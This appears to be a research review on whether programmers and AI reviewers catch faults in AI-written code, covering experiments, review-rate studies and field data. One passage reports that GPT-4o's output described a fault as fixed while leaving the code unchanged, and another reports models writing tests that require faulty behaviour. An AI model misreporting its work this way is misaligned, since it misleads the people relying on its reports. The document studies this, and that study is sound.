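The half-hour limit on attention that Sellen and Horvitz cite applies least well to programmers, since even the pilots' callouts showed no decline over a flight segment. We also can't learn much about ordinary code review from the dramatic failures that occur when people take over from automation, because reviewers have time to think.

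Sellen and Horvitz also raise the possibility of having the machine monitor the person, as spelling checkers already do, which would avoid much of the problem. In programming, a person would write the code and an AI would look for faults in it. The programmer would keep the understanding and practice that come with writing, and a reviewing AI doesn't get bored. But a team working this way would lose most of the speed that makes people want agents, so it might reserve the arrangement for the small part of its code where a missed fault would do the most harm.

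## Experiments on whether programmers catch faults in AI-written code

Studies of pilots can suggest why programmers miss faults in AI-written code, but not how often they do. Several groups of researchers have now tested programmers directly. A fair test needs three things:

- The researchers have to know where the faults are, or they can't count the misses. They also need to include sound code, since someone who objects to everything would catch every fault.
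- Participants need roughly the incentives they would have at work. One developer whom Alami and colleagues interviewed said, "I need to look through the result line by line, I'm accountable for it."
- Some participants have to work without AI. They will make mistakes too and overlook some of them, so a high miss rate with AI doesn't show that AI has made things worse.

Five experiments meet some of these conditions. In three of them, researchers planted the faults. Dissanayake and colleagues put them in functions that a coding agent returned. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked people to judge AI-written statements about code. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) inserted wrong suggestions into a code-completion tool. The other two experiments compared people who had AI with people who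 didn't. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) reported one in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*. Guangrui Fan and colleagues presented the other at CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction, and CHI 2026 map's *When Help Hurts* reviews their paper.

| Experiment | Participants | Planted faults? | Comparison without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 | Yes | No |
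| Kaufman and Murali | 86 | Yes | No |
| Hutchison and colleagues | 55 | Yes | No |
| Perry and colleagues | 47 | No | Yes |
| Fan and colleagues | 60 | No | Yes |

None of the five studies does both, so they can't show whether people miss more faults in an agent's code than in their own. Participants in the first four also had weak incentives, since they received a payment, a gift card or course credit for taking part and wouldn't have to maintain the code. The reviewers whom Yu and colleagues followed on GitHub were working on real software, but nobody knows which of the changes they approved were faulty.

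### Silent defects and visible failures

In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, each participant had an agent write six short Python functions in two rounds of three. Each round included one correct function, one with a silent defect, and one that failed the automatic checks and came with a comment that exposed the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent. The order of the three kinds varied between participants but stayed the same across each participant's two rounds.

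Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%:

| Task | What the agent got wrong | Resolved | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timetable | Joined classes that meet end to end | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Attendance | Dropped members who went to more than one class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Equipment | Kept a machine's first reading instead of its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Waiting list | Kept a member's first listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
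| Tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different after sorting | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Billing | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The overall figure depends on which faults the researchers planted, and a different six could easily have given 20% or 60%. Two-thirds of the functions had one kind of fault or the other. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so the same programmers might catch fewer of these faults in code that was mostly correct. But they might also check code more carefully if they had to keep using it.

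Participants' confidence was almost useless as a warning that a defect remained. In 34 of the 43 unresolved cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 for resolved defects and 3.49 for unresolved ones. Sixteen people resolved one defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. But finding a fault may itself make people feel thorough, so the thoroughness rating might be less useful for predicting misses than it appears.

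Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the extra time went to repairing the defect and testing the repair, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have exposed the other defects. Participants also went without typing for 62% of the time on resolved tasks and 43% on the others. They may have been reading and thinking, or waiting for the agent to make the repair.

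Skill in Python seemed to help. Self-described beginners resolved 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This pattern is roughly what we would expect if people miss faults because they don't understand the code well enough. Heart and breathing measurements didn't separate resolved from unresolved cases, which is another reason for caution about the EEG readings in the study by Schutz and colleagues.

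### Whether one failure makes people careful

Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants caught about two in five silent defects whether a visible failure, which might remind people that the agent makes mistakes, came earlier or later. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after the visible failure but only 1 of 11 when a correct task separated the two, so it seems that one success was enough to make them relax again.

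This result is too fragile to rely on. The 11 cases came from just six people, and if those six had resolved two defects instead of one, the difference would no longer be significant on a standard test (p would be about 0.14). Each person kept the same order in both rounds, so these six always met the silent defect last in the round, when they may have been hurrying to finish. The two groups also had only the equipment and waiting-list tasks in common. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but they had to estimate that difficulty from 11 or 12 people per task.

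The size of the drop is also suspicious. People who had not yet encountered a visible failure in the round caught 39% of silent defects. If a failure makes people careful for a while and the effect then fades, they should return to about 39%, not fall to 9%. Something else probably made these six people catch fewer defects, such as harder tasks or weaker Python skills. Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive and recommend a larger study that varies the timing of the warning independently.

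### Why people improved in the second round

Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). If their attention had simply declined, the share should have fallen. Data from participants' watches suggested that their arousal fell during the session, even as they caught more faults.

The participants went beyond the required checks in about 92% of cases in both rounds. But in the second round they examined a relevant risk in 63% of cases, up from 50%, and recognised the defect in 54%, up from 31%. After the researchers allowed for differences between tasks, the improvements in recognising and resolving defects were statistically significant, but the improvement in choosing what to examine was not.

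Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions did. One participant, who had not expected to fail a task, concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions". The second round therefore partly shows what people do after a warning, and the first is probably a better guide to ordinary work. Practice may also have helped in the second round, but because everyone got the feedback, we can't separate its effect from that of practice.

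The improvement doesn't prove that attention held up, since feedback also reduces the decline seen in ordinary vigilance experiments, but any decline here was smaller than the combined gains from feedback and practice. Participants got better at checking, but their confidence on these tasks hardly changed, going from 4.17 to 4.09, so they remained about as sure of code they had got wrong.

### Judging statements about code

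An assertion is a line of code that states a condition that must be true and raises an error if it isn't. Some researchers hope programmers could review a few assertions about a function's result instead of reading the whole function. This would save effort only if programmers can tell when an assertion is wrong.

Kaufman and Murali gave 86 programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, ten short Python functions each. Each function came with an AI-written assertion about its result, and half the assertions were correct. Participants could assume the function itself was correct. They accepted 74% of the correct assertions and rejected 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether or not they had judged correctly.

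The incorrect assertion that was hardest to spot tested a function that returns the items two lists share, without duplicates. If one list contains 1, 1 and 2 and the other contains 1 and 4, the function should return a single 1. The assertion checked for two 1s, so it would have raised an error when the result was correct. Only 10% of the people who saw the assertion noticed the mistake.

Kaufman and Murali suggest that programmers may lean towards accepting what an AI produces. The formulas for sensitivity (d') and the criterion (c) allow a rough check. Participants rejected 49% of the incorrect assertions (hits) and 26% of the correct ones (false alarms), which gives a d' of about 0.6 and a c of about 0.3. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion of 0, they would have rejected 62% of the incorrect assertions and 38% of the correct ones. So they did lean towards accepting, but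 without that lean they would still have missed 38% of the incorrect assertions, down from 51%. The larger problem is that they couldn't tell correct assertions from incorrect ones very well. They also didn't lean towards accepting in every case. For a function that matches parentheses, 82% rejected the incorrect assertion but only 18% accepted the correct one.

Participants took an average of 123 seconds to catch an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds to wrongly accept one. They didn't have to repair anything, which may be why the gap is much smaller than in the experiment with the agent. This result is better evidence than the agent experiment that finding a fault takes longer than overlooking one, but it doesn't show that people who overlooked a fault would have found it with more time.

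Most of the assertions came with a comment that described them in words, but participants judged these assertions no more accurately than the ones without comments. When the comment left out part of what the assertion required, participants were 54% accurate and rated their confidence at 4.25 out of 5, compared with 63% and 3.99 when there was no comment. The drop in accuracy was statistically significant only in comparison with exact comments. Still, smooth but incomplete explanations seem to make people feel they understand.

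Experience made no detectable difference to accuracy, unlike in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues. Perhaps this is because few programmers are used to reading assertions. It may also matter that an assertion covers every possible input. Fakhoury and colleagues' participants did much better after judging concrete tests, where they only had to say what should happen in one case.

### Wrong suggestions in a code-completion tool

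Hutchison and colleagues built a tool called Clover, which suggests one line at a time as a programmer types, much like Copilot. Fifty-five students on a first-year Java course used it for up to an hour on a standard exercise. The researchers had Clover occasionally suggest a line that didn't fit what the student was doing, such as one that counted down when the program needed to count up. Students didn't know about these "attention checks", and they failed one if they accepted the line without immediately changing or deleting it.

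Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions with the Tab key tended to fail more attention checks (a correlation of 0.73). Much of this correlation arises because students failed a check by accepting a planted suggestion. A student who accepts 60% of suggestions without reading them will fail about 60% of the checks, and one who accepts nothing will pass them all. To measure judgement, we need to know how much less often each student accepted planted suggestions than ordinary ones.

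Failing the checks also correlated only weakly (−0.17) with the number of tests the finished program passed. Students who looked at suggestions for longer failed somewhat fewer checks (−0.26) but did slightly worse on the exercise. Students who ran their code more often tended to fail more checks. Hutchison and colleagues suggest that some students accepted lines quickly and relied on running the program to find mistakes. Mozannar and colleagues had similarly seen experienced programmers accept Copilot's suggestions first and read them afterwards.

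A programmer who accepts a suggestion quickly may or may not have been able to check it. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) describes a study by Barke and colleagues of 20 programmers, who used Copilot to work faster when they knew what they wanted and to explore when they were unsure. A programmer who already has the line in mind can check a suggestion at a glance, but a beginner who doesn't know what should come next can't check it even in 12 seconds, the average time the students took.

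### Working with and without AI

Perry and colleagues ran their experiment when the tools were much weaker. They gave people programming tasks with security risks, such as encrypting a message or adding a record to a database, and analysed the results of five tasks. They randomly assigned 33 people to use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model and 14 to work without it. Everyone could search the internet. People with the assistant wrote insecure code more often on four of the five tasks, and they were more likely to believe that their code was secure.

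This is close to the comparison needed to test the argument, but the finished code doesn't show whether the assistant introduced more security faults or people were worse at noticing them. The group without AI was also small, and two-thirds of all participants were undergraduates.

*Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) describes an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues that found a smaller effect, with only 10% more security faults when people wrote C code with AI suggestions. This may not conflict with the findings of Perry and colleagues, who saw mixed effects on their own C task. The same source reports a 2023 replication of an earlier test of the suggestions themselves, in which the insecure share fell from 36.54% to 27.25%. That test measured the tools' output, so it doesn't show whether people had become any better at noticing faults. All these figures come from tools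 that are several generations old, so it would be wrong to use them as estimates for current agents.

Fan and colleagues got a more favourable result for AI. They gave each of 60 participants three Python tasks and compared working without AI with three ways of using the same model: suggestions while typing, a chat window, and structured prompts. According to the review by CHI 2026 map, AI reduced the immediate workload, made people faster and made their code more correct. But stress and fatigue rose from task to task, and part of the rise was associated with what Fan and colleagues call verification load.

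The researchers measured verification load from failed runs, the time before the first successful compilation, how much code people rewrote, pauses, and switches between activities. Checking may have tired people out, or people who were already tired may have paused and made mistakes more often. Pauses are also a questionable measure of burden, since people in the agent experiment who went longer without typing were more likely to resolve the defect.

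The lower workload seems to contradict White and colleagues, who found that having an AI to consult made reading code more demanding, regardless of how long the code was or how well the reader knew Java. The results probably differ because Fan and colleagues' participants could hand over some of the writing to the AI, while White and colleagues' students had no writing to do.

Participants did worse with AI in Perry and colleagues' experiment but better in Fan and colleagues'. The models differ in age, and code can pass every test of correctness and still be insecure. Neither experiment supports a general claim that people who check AI-written code end up with worse software than people who write their own, and neither shows that fatigue makes programmers miss faults. Fan and colleagues found that fatigue rose, but correctness was better with AI. Perry and colleagues saw no sign that fatigue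 affected the answers in sessions of up to two hours.

### What kind of miss each one was

A missed fault can have at least four causes: the person's attention lapsed, they never tried to check, their check was too generic to expose the fault, or they misread the evidence. The counts that Dissanayake and colleagues give for each step of checking make it possible to divide their 43 unresolved cases by round:

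| What happened | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| No check beyond the required one | 3 | 3 |
| Only generic checks | 14 | 9 |
| Checked a different risk | 3 | 2 |
| Misread the evidence | 4 | 1 |
| Recognised the fault but didn't repair it | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 26 | 17 |

The table has no row for lapsed attention because it leaves no distinct trace in a log. It is the only one of the four causes that should be called a "vigilance error". To demonstrate it, researchers would have to show that people catch a fault when they are fresh, miss the same kind later in a session, and catch it again after a rest. None of the five experiments tested this. Kaufman and Murali designed theirs to avoid lapses in attention. They stopped at ten functions because people in a pilot lost attention after that, and they excluded anyone who failed an attention check. The remaining participants still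 missed half of the incorrect assertions.

Students who accepted the planted suggestions in Clover are the most likely to have made vigilance errors. A student who knows Java can see that a line counts the wrong way, so accepting it may well be a lapse. But some students may have been planning to check later, and the correlations cover each student's whole session, so they can't show whether failures became more common as the hour went on.

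Never trying to check an agent's code is sensible if the agent's record justifies it and complacent otherwise. Not trying to check accounts for few of the misses in the laboratory, but it may be more common at work, where no researcher is watching. For *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 developers who regularly use coding agents. Ten said they rarely reviewed the agent's code line by line and inspected it only when the results were wrong. Developers who work this way miss every silent defect until somebody notices the damage. Some people skip the checks knowingly. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one person said that doing so was "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness.

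Generic checks and checks of the wrong risk, which together account for 28 of the 43 cases, are both problems of knowledge. In Kaufman and Murali's follow-up study, ten programmers thought aloud while judging assertions. They often looked for an example that would break the assertion, but mostly after they had begun to suspect it. This suggests how such checks happen, since people who see nothing suspicious have little reason to construct the test that would prove them wrong.

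The cause of misread evidence is harder to identify, but tiredness is unlikely to be the main reason. A tired person might look at a wrong total and not take it in, but participants misread the evidence less often in the second round, when they had been working for longer. They misread it in 4 of the 15 cases where they had produced it in the first round, and in only 1 of 20 in the second. They had probably learned from the feedback that a strange result could mean the agent was wrong.

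## From a missed fault to faulty software in use

A fault that a reviewer misses harms users only if every later check misses it too. In the laboratory experiments, the work ended when participants handed over their code. Most software teams have further checks, so whether more faults reach users depends on both how well people review and what the later checks catch.

### What the other checks can find

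The checks work in different ways, so they are good at finding different faults. The billing function that ignored refunds is a hard case for most of them:

| Check | How it works | Would it catch the billing fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | Run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones | Yes, if someone wrote a suitable test with a refund |
| Static analysis | Examines the code without running it and looks for suspicious patterns | Probably not, because the code is well formed |
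| AI reviewer | A language model reads the change and comments on it | Yes, if the model works out how refunds should be handled |
| Staged release and monitoring | A few users get the new version first, while the team watches for errors | Not quickly, because nothing crashes |
| Rollback | The team restores the previous version | No, but it stops the damage once someone notices |

The last two checks limit the harm a fault does. Suppose a company sends 10,000 invoices a day, one in 100 includes a refund, and the new billing function handles 5% of invoices on its first day. It gets the five with refunds wrong. If a customer complains that day, the company can restore the old version and correct five invoices. If nobody complains, the company uses the new version for every invoice and sends 100 wrong ones a day. A function that crashed on refunds would probably have set off an alarm on the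 first day, so staged release protects much better against crashes than against silent defects.

### Total faults and faults per change

As an invented example, suppose 10% of changes are faulty, review catches 60% of the faults and tests catch 50%. If the two checks work independently, the number of faults that escape is

N·p·(1 − r)·(1 − t)

where N is the number of changes, p the share that are faulty, and r and t the shares of faults that review and tests catch. The table compares this team with one that doubles its output:

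| | Changes | Faulty | Left after review | Left after tests | Escaped per 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Double the output, review catches 40% | 200 | 20 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| The same, but tests catch 75% | 200 | 20 | 12 | 3 | 1.5 |

In the second row, the number of escaped faults triples from two to six. Worse review accounts for only half of the increase, because doubling the output would have raised the number to four even if review had not worsened.

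Better tests then bring the rate of faults per change below where it started, but the total number of faults is still higher. The rate is the better measure of whether the team's checking has got worse. The total matters more to customers if all the changes go into one service they depend on. If the extra changes go into separate products, the users of each product may encounter fewer faults than before.

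### Why review might weaken as output grows

The example assumes that review gets worse when output doubles. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose several reasons why it might. They collected articles and Reddit threads about code review, had language models label the arguments in a sample of 3,100, and built a causal theory from the labels, largely by hand.

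In their theory, more code means more work for each reviewer, who then reads less deeply, loses motivation and finds fewer faults. AI-written code also looks polished, which makes reviewers less suspicious, and no human author formed the intention behind it, so reviewers have to reconstruct what it was meant to do. Because they read less deeply, reviewers also understand the software less well, which makes their next review worse. If that is right, a few months of overload could weaken a team's reviewing even after the load falls.

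Other links in the theory work in the opposite direction. Sceptical reviewers read more deeply, and a team can keep time for careful reading by requiring human approval only for risky changes. Practitioners disagree about whether automated review improves code quality.

Agarwal and colleagues say that their theory is untested. Their sources include vendors promoting their own products, and language models may have written some of the documents. The study identifies mechanisms that researchers should measure, but it can't show how large their effects are.

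### Checks that miss the same faults

Multiplying the miss rates works only if tests are as good at finding the faults that reviewers missed as at finding faults in general. In the first row of the example, reviewers would catch six of the ten faults and tests would catch five, so the formula gives two escaped faults. But if the five that tests catch include all four that reviewers missed, none escape, and if reviewers had already caught all five, four escape.

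The true number will usually be above two, because some faults are hard for every check to catch. Suppose five of the ten faults are obvious, and review and tests each catch 90% of those. The other five are subtle, and review catches 30% of them while tests catch 10%. Overall, review still catches 60% and tests 50%, but 3.2 faults escape on average, nearly all of them subtle.

A team creates this problem when it has the same model write the code, the tests and the review. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) found that when language models generated tests after seeing faulty code, fault detection was only 14%, significantly worse than when they generated the tests independently. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) explains that a model shown faulty code may treat the faulty behaviour as intended and write a test that requires it. For the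 timetable function, the model might write a test that expects classes meeting at ten o'clock to become one long booking. This test would pass on the faulty function but fail if a programmer later corrected it, so the correction would look like the mistake.

A project's own tests can miss faults too. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) replaced human-written changes in open-source projects with changes written by language models, then ran the projects' tests. Inspecting 212 changes by hand showed that a high pass rate did not guarantee correct code. In one case, GPT-4o's output confidently described the fault as fixed, but the code was unchanged and so would still pass any test it had passed before.

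People can also miss the same faults as an agent. In a sample of GitHub projects, Agarwal and colleagues found that 40.1% of agents' pull requests were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. A developer who misunderstood the requirement when writing the prompt will probably still misunderstand it when reading the result.

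Letting agents check their own work seems to be common. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders*, describes a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. In it, 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code the agents had written. But 82% said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code, so in many of these organisations both agents and people must review the code.

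### How much AI reviewers find

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 changes from open-source projects, each containing a fault that people had later confirmed and fixed. Each reviewer was given the change and the project as they were at the time, but was not told that there was a fault. Three language models then judged whether any of the reviewer's five most serious comments identified the fault.

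The best reviewer used Claude Opus 5 and found 71.9% of the faults. Claude Opus 4.6, from about five months earlier, had found 47.7%. The best reviewer's result differed between two groups of faults:

- It found 79.6% of the faults that human reviewers had caught before the change went in.
- It found 64.2% of the faults that people discovered only afterwards.

The second figure is more useful for estimating how many faults escape, because those faults had already got past the project's other checks. If AI and human reviewers had unrelated blind spots, we would expect the two figures to be similar. The gap suggests some overlap, although the two groups of faults may also differ in other ways. The AI reviewer still found most of what people had missed. If it did as well on the six faults that escaped in the second row of the example, and somebody acted on its comments, only about two would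 remain.

That estimate is probably optimistic. The benchmark can't include faults that nobody has found, which may be the hardest ones. The models may also have been trained on some of these open-source projects, including the later fixes. On 800 changes from one company's private code, which the models can't have seen, performance dropped by up to 25.5%. Yang and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the faults in the private code, more of which required knowledge of the wider project.

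The scores also don't count useless comments. If an AI reviewer left five comments on each of 200 changes, someone would have to sort through 1,000 to find the few that identify an escaped fault. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which AI-generated reviews led expert developers to find more minor problems, but didn't increase the number of serious problems they found or save them time. So an AI reviewer can find a serious fault without helping the team much if its trivial comments distract the person reading them.

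AI reviewers also have weaknesses. Even the best one ran code in only 9.7% of its turns, and spent most of the rest reading and searching. Some reviewers relied on misleading descriptions of a change. If an agent misinterprets a request and writes a description that matches its misinterpretation, the AI reviewer may accept both the change and the description.

Using several agents to review each change improved detection by 4.7% and cost 5.55 times as much. Prompting a single agent to explore more improved detection by 5.8% and cost 10% more. The small benefit from extra agents is roughly what we would expect if they mostly missed the same faults. *Vibe Coding* reports that three developers used about 100 agents to review every pull request, issue and commit, and ran up an OpenAI bill of $1.3 million in 30 days.

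### Changes that no person reviews

The catch rate for human review also depends on how many changes people review. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the same share as for human-written ones. By this measure people have become more careful, whereas Yu and colleagues reported habituation. The two studies can both be right because they measure different things, and people can approve changes more readily even as fewer changes skip review.

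*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a small number of prolific contributors accounted for most of it. Developers who ran fleets of agents had the lowest rate, below 30%. Their work was already reviewed less often than their colleagues' in early 2024, before these tools were in use, when about half of their pull requests received a review.

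### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed field evidence comes from one mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer opened 2.09 times as many pull requests a month as in early 2025.

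The number of pull requests in the whole company grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. Review changed a lot:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a human-written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Throughout, human reviewers approved about half of the pull requests without comment. As in the study by Yu and colleagues, fewer comments don't prove that people read less.

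He et al. found no sign of the collapse in quality that we might expect if human review had been stopping most faults. They describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it drifted from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly.

#### What a flat revert rate can hide

The revert rate is the share of pull requests that are reverts, so it can fall while the number of reverts rises. He and colleagues estimate that, with AI use at its April 2026 level, developers opened 1.8 times as many pull requests and 1.4 times as many reverts as they would have otherwise. By these estimates, the revert rate was about a fifth lower than it would have been.

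Teams also often repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one, and such a repair doesn't count as a revert. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall. Some of these may have fixed old faults that AI had made easier to repair. AI tools also write clearer titles, which made fixes easier for the researchers to identify. Developers were more likely to open a bug fix within a week of merging an AI-labelled change than after other changes, but their likelihood of opening a new feature rose by about as much. This suggests they were busier, not that they were repairing more AI mistakes, though the researchers couldn't tell which change each fix was meant to repair.

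A team can revert a change only after somebody notices that it is faulty. Silent defects may take months to appear, and most of the company's AI-written code was recent because the AI-labelled share of pull requests rose fastest after November 2025. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not cover defects, incidents or maintainability, and conclude only that the company's quality did not suddenly drop.

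The revert rate might have stayed flat even if the argument about bad reviewing is correct. Suppose a review with a comment catches 60% of faults and every other human review catches none. The fall from 39% to 21% would then raise the share of faults that human review misses from 77% to 87%. Only about 14% more faults per change would get past human review, and automated review could easily have offset that increase. The flat rate is therefore strong evidence against a collapse, but only weak evidence against the claim that people check badly.

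### From code to software that people use

Much AI-written code may never reach users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared more than 100,000 GitHub developers before and after they adopted AI tools, using similar developers from a year earlier as controls. Developers who used every generation of tools, up to autonomous agents, made 180% more commits and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases.

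Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. People still have to review the changes, combine them and decide what to publish, so writing more code adds little to the finished output unless they also do more of this work. If that is right, people are still holding back some of the extra code, which is mildly reassuring. At the company that He and colleagues studied, however, most of the extra pull requests were merged.

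Faults may have risen by more than 30%, even though releases rose by only that much. If all of the extra commits were published, the average release would contain more than twice as many commits as before (2.8/1.3 ≈ 2.2), with more room for faults. If most of them were abandoned, their faults harm nobody. Demirer and colleagues can judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, so they can't say how many faults the releases contain. They found that the number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months rose in none of them. A faulty app that hardly anyone opens does little damage, but many business systems don't appear in app stores, so these figures don't cover them.

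Problems can also accumulate in the code itself. An earlier paper, *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), compared 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that hadn't. Most adopted it between August 2024 and March 2025. The adopters added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the gains disappeared after two months. Static analysis warnings rose by 30% and code complexity by about 42%, and both stayed higher.

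Larger codebases produce more warnings, and once the researchers accounted for size and other changes in the projects, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, but complexity was still 9% higher. Static-analysis warnings aren't confirmed faults, and complex code can be correct, so neither result shows that users experienced more failures. But complex code is harder to understand, which could make later reviews less effective. The tools have improved much since the study, and many of these projects had only a few contributors, so the figures may not apply to a large company using current agents.

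### Reports of failures in use

Surveys give a worse picture than the company's revert rate. According to Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code*, a New Relic study found that a large majority of organisations had at least one production failure tied to AI code in six months. New Relic sells software for monitoring live systems, so it benefits if companies worry about such failures. Once AI writes most of a company's code, we would also expect it to be involved in most failures, even if it makes fewer mistakes than people do.

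The same study reports that AI-generated code introduces nearly twice as many critical problems in use as "peer-reviewed human-authored code". The human code had been reviewed, but the AI code may not have been, so the difference may be partly due to review rather than to who wrote the code.

A detailed account of an outage could show how one fault got through, if the organisation responsible wrote it. The account would need to include which change caused the outage, whether an agent wrote that change, who read it and which checks it passed. Without the last two details, readers could not tell whether a reviewer missed the fault, nobody reviewed the change, or the fault arose later from how the system was set up.

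Most teams apparently don't track how many defects reach production. In the CodeRabbit-sponsored survey that Kerner describes, only 22% of respondents said their organisations did, and 24% said they tracked no code-review measures at all. A team that doesn't track these defects can count the changes it ships, but it can't tell whether more or fewer faults are reaching its users.
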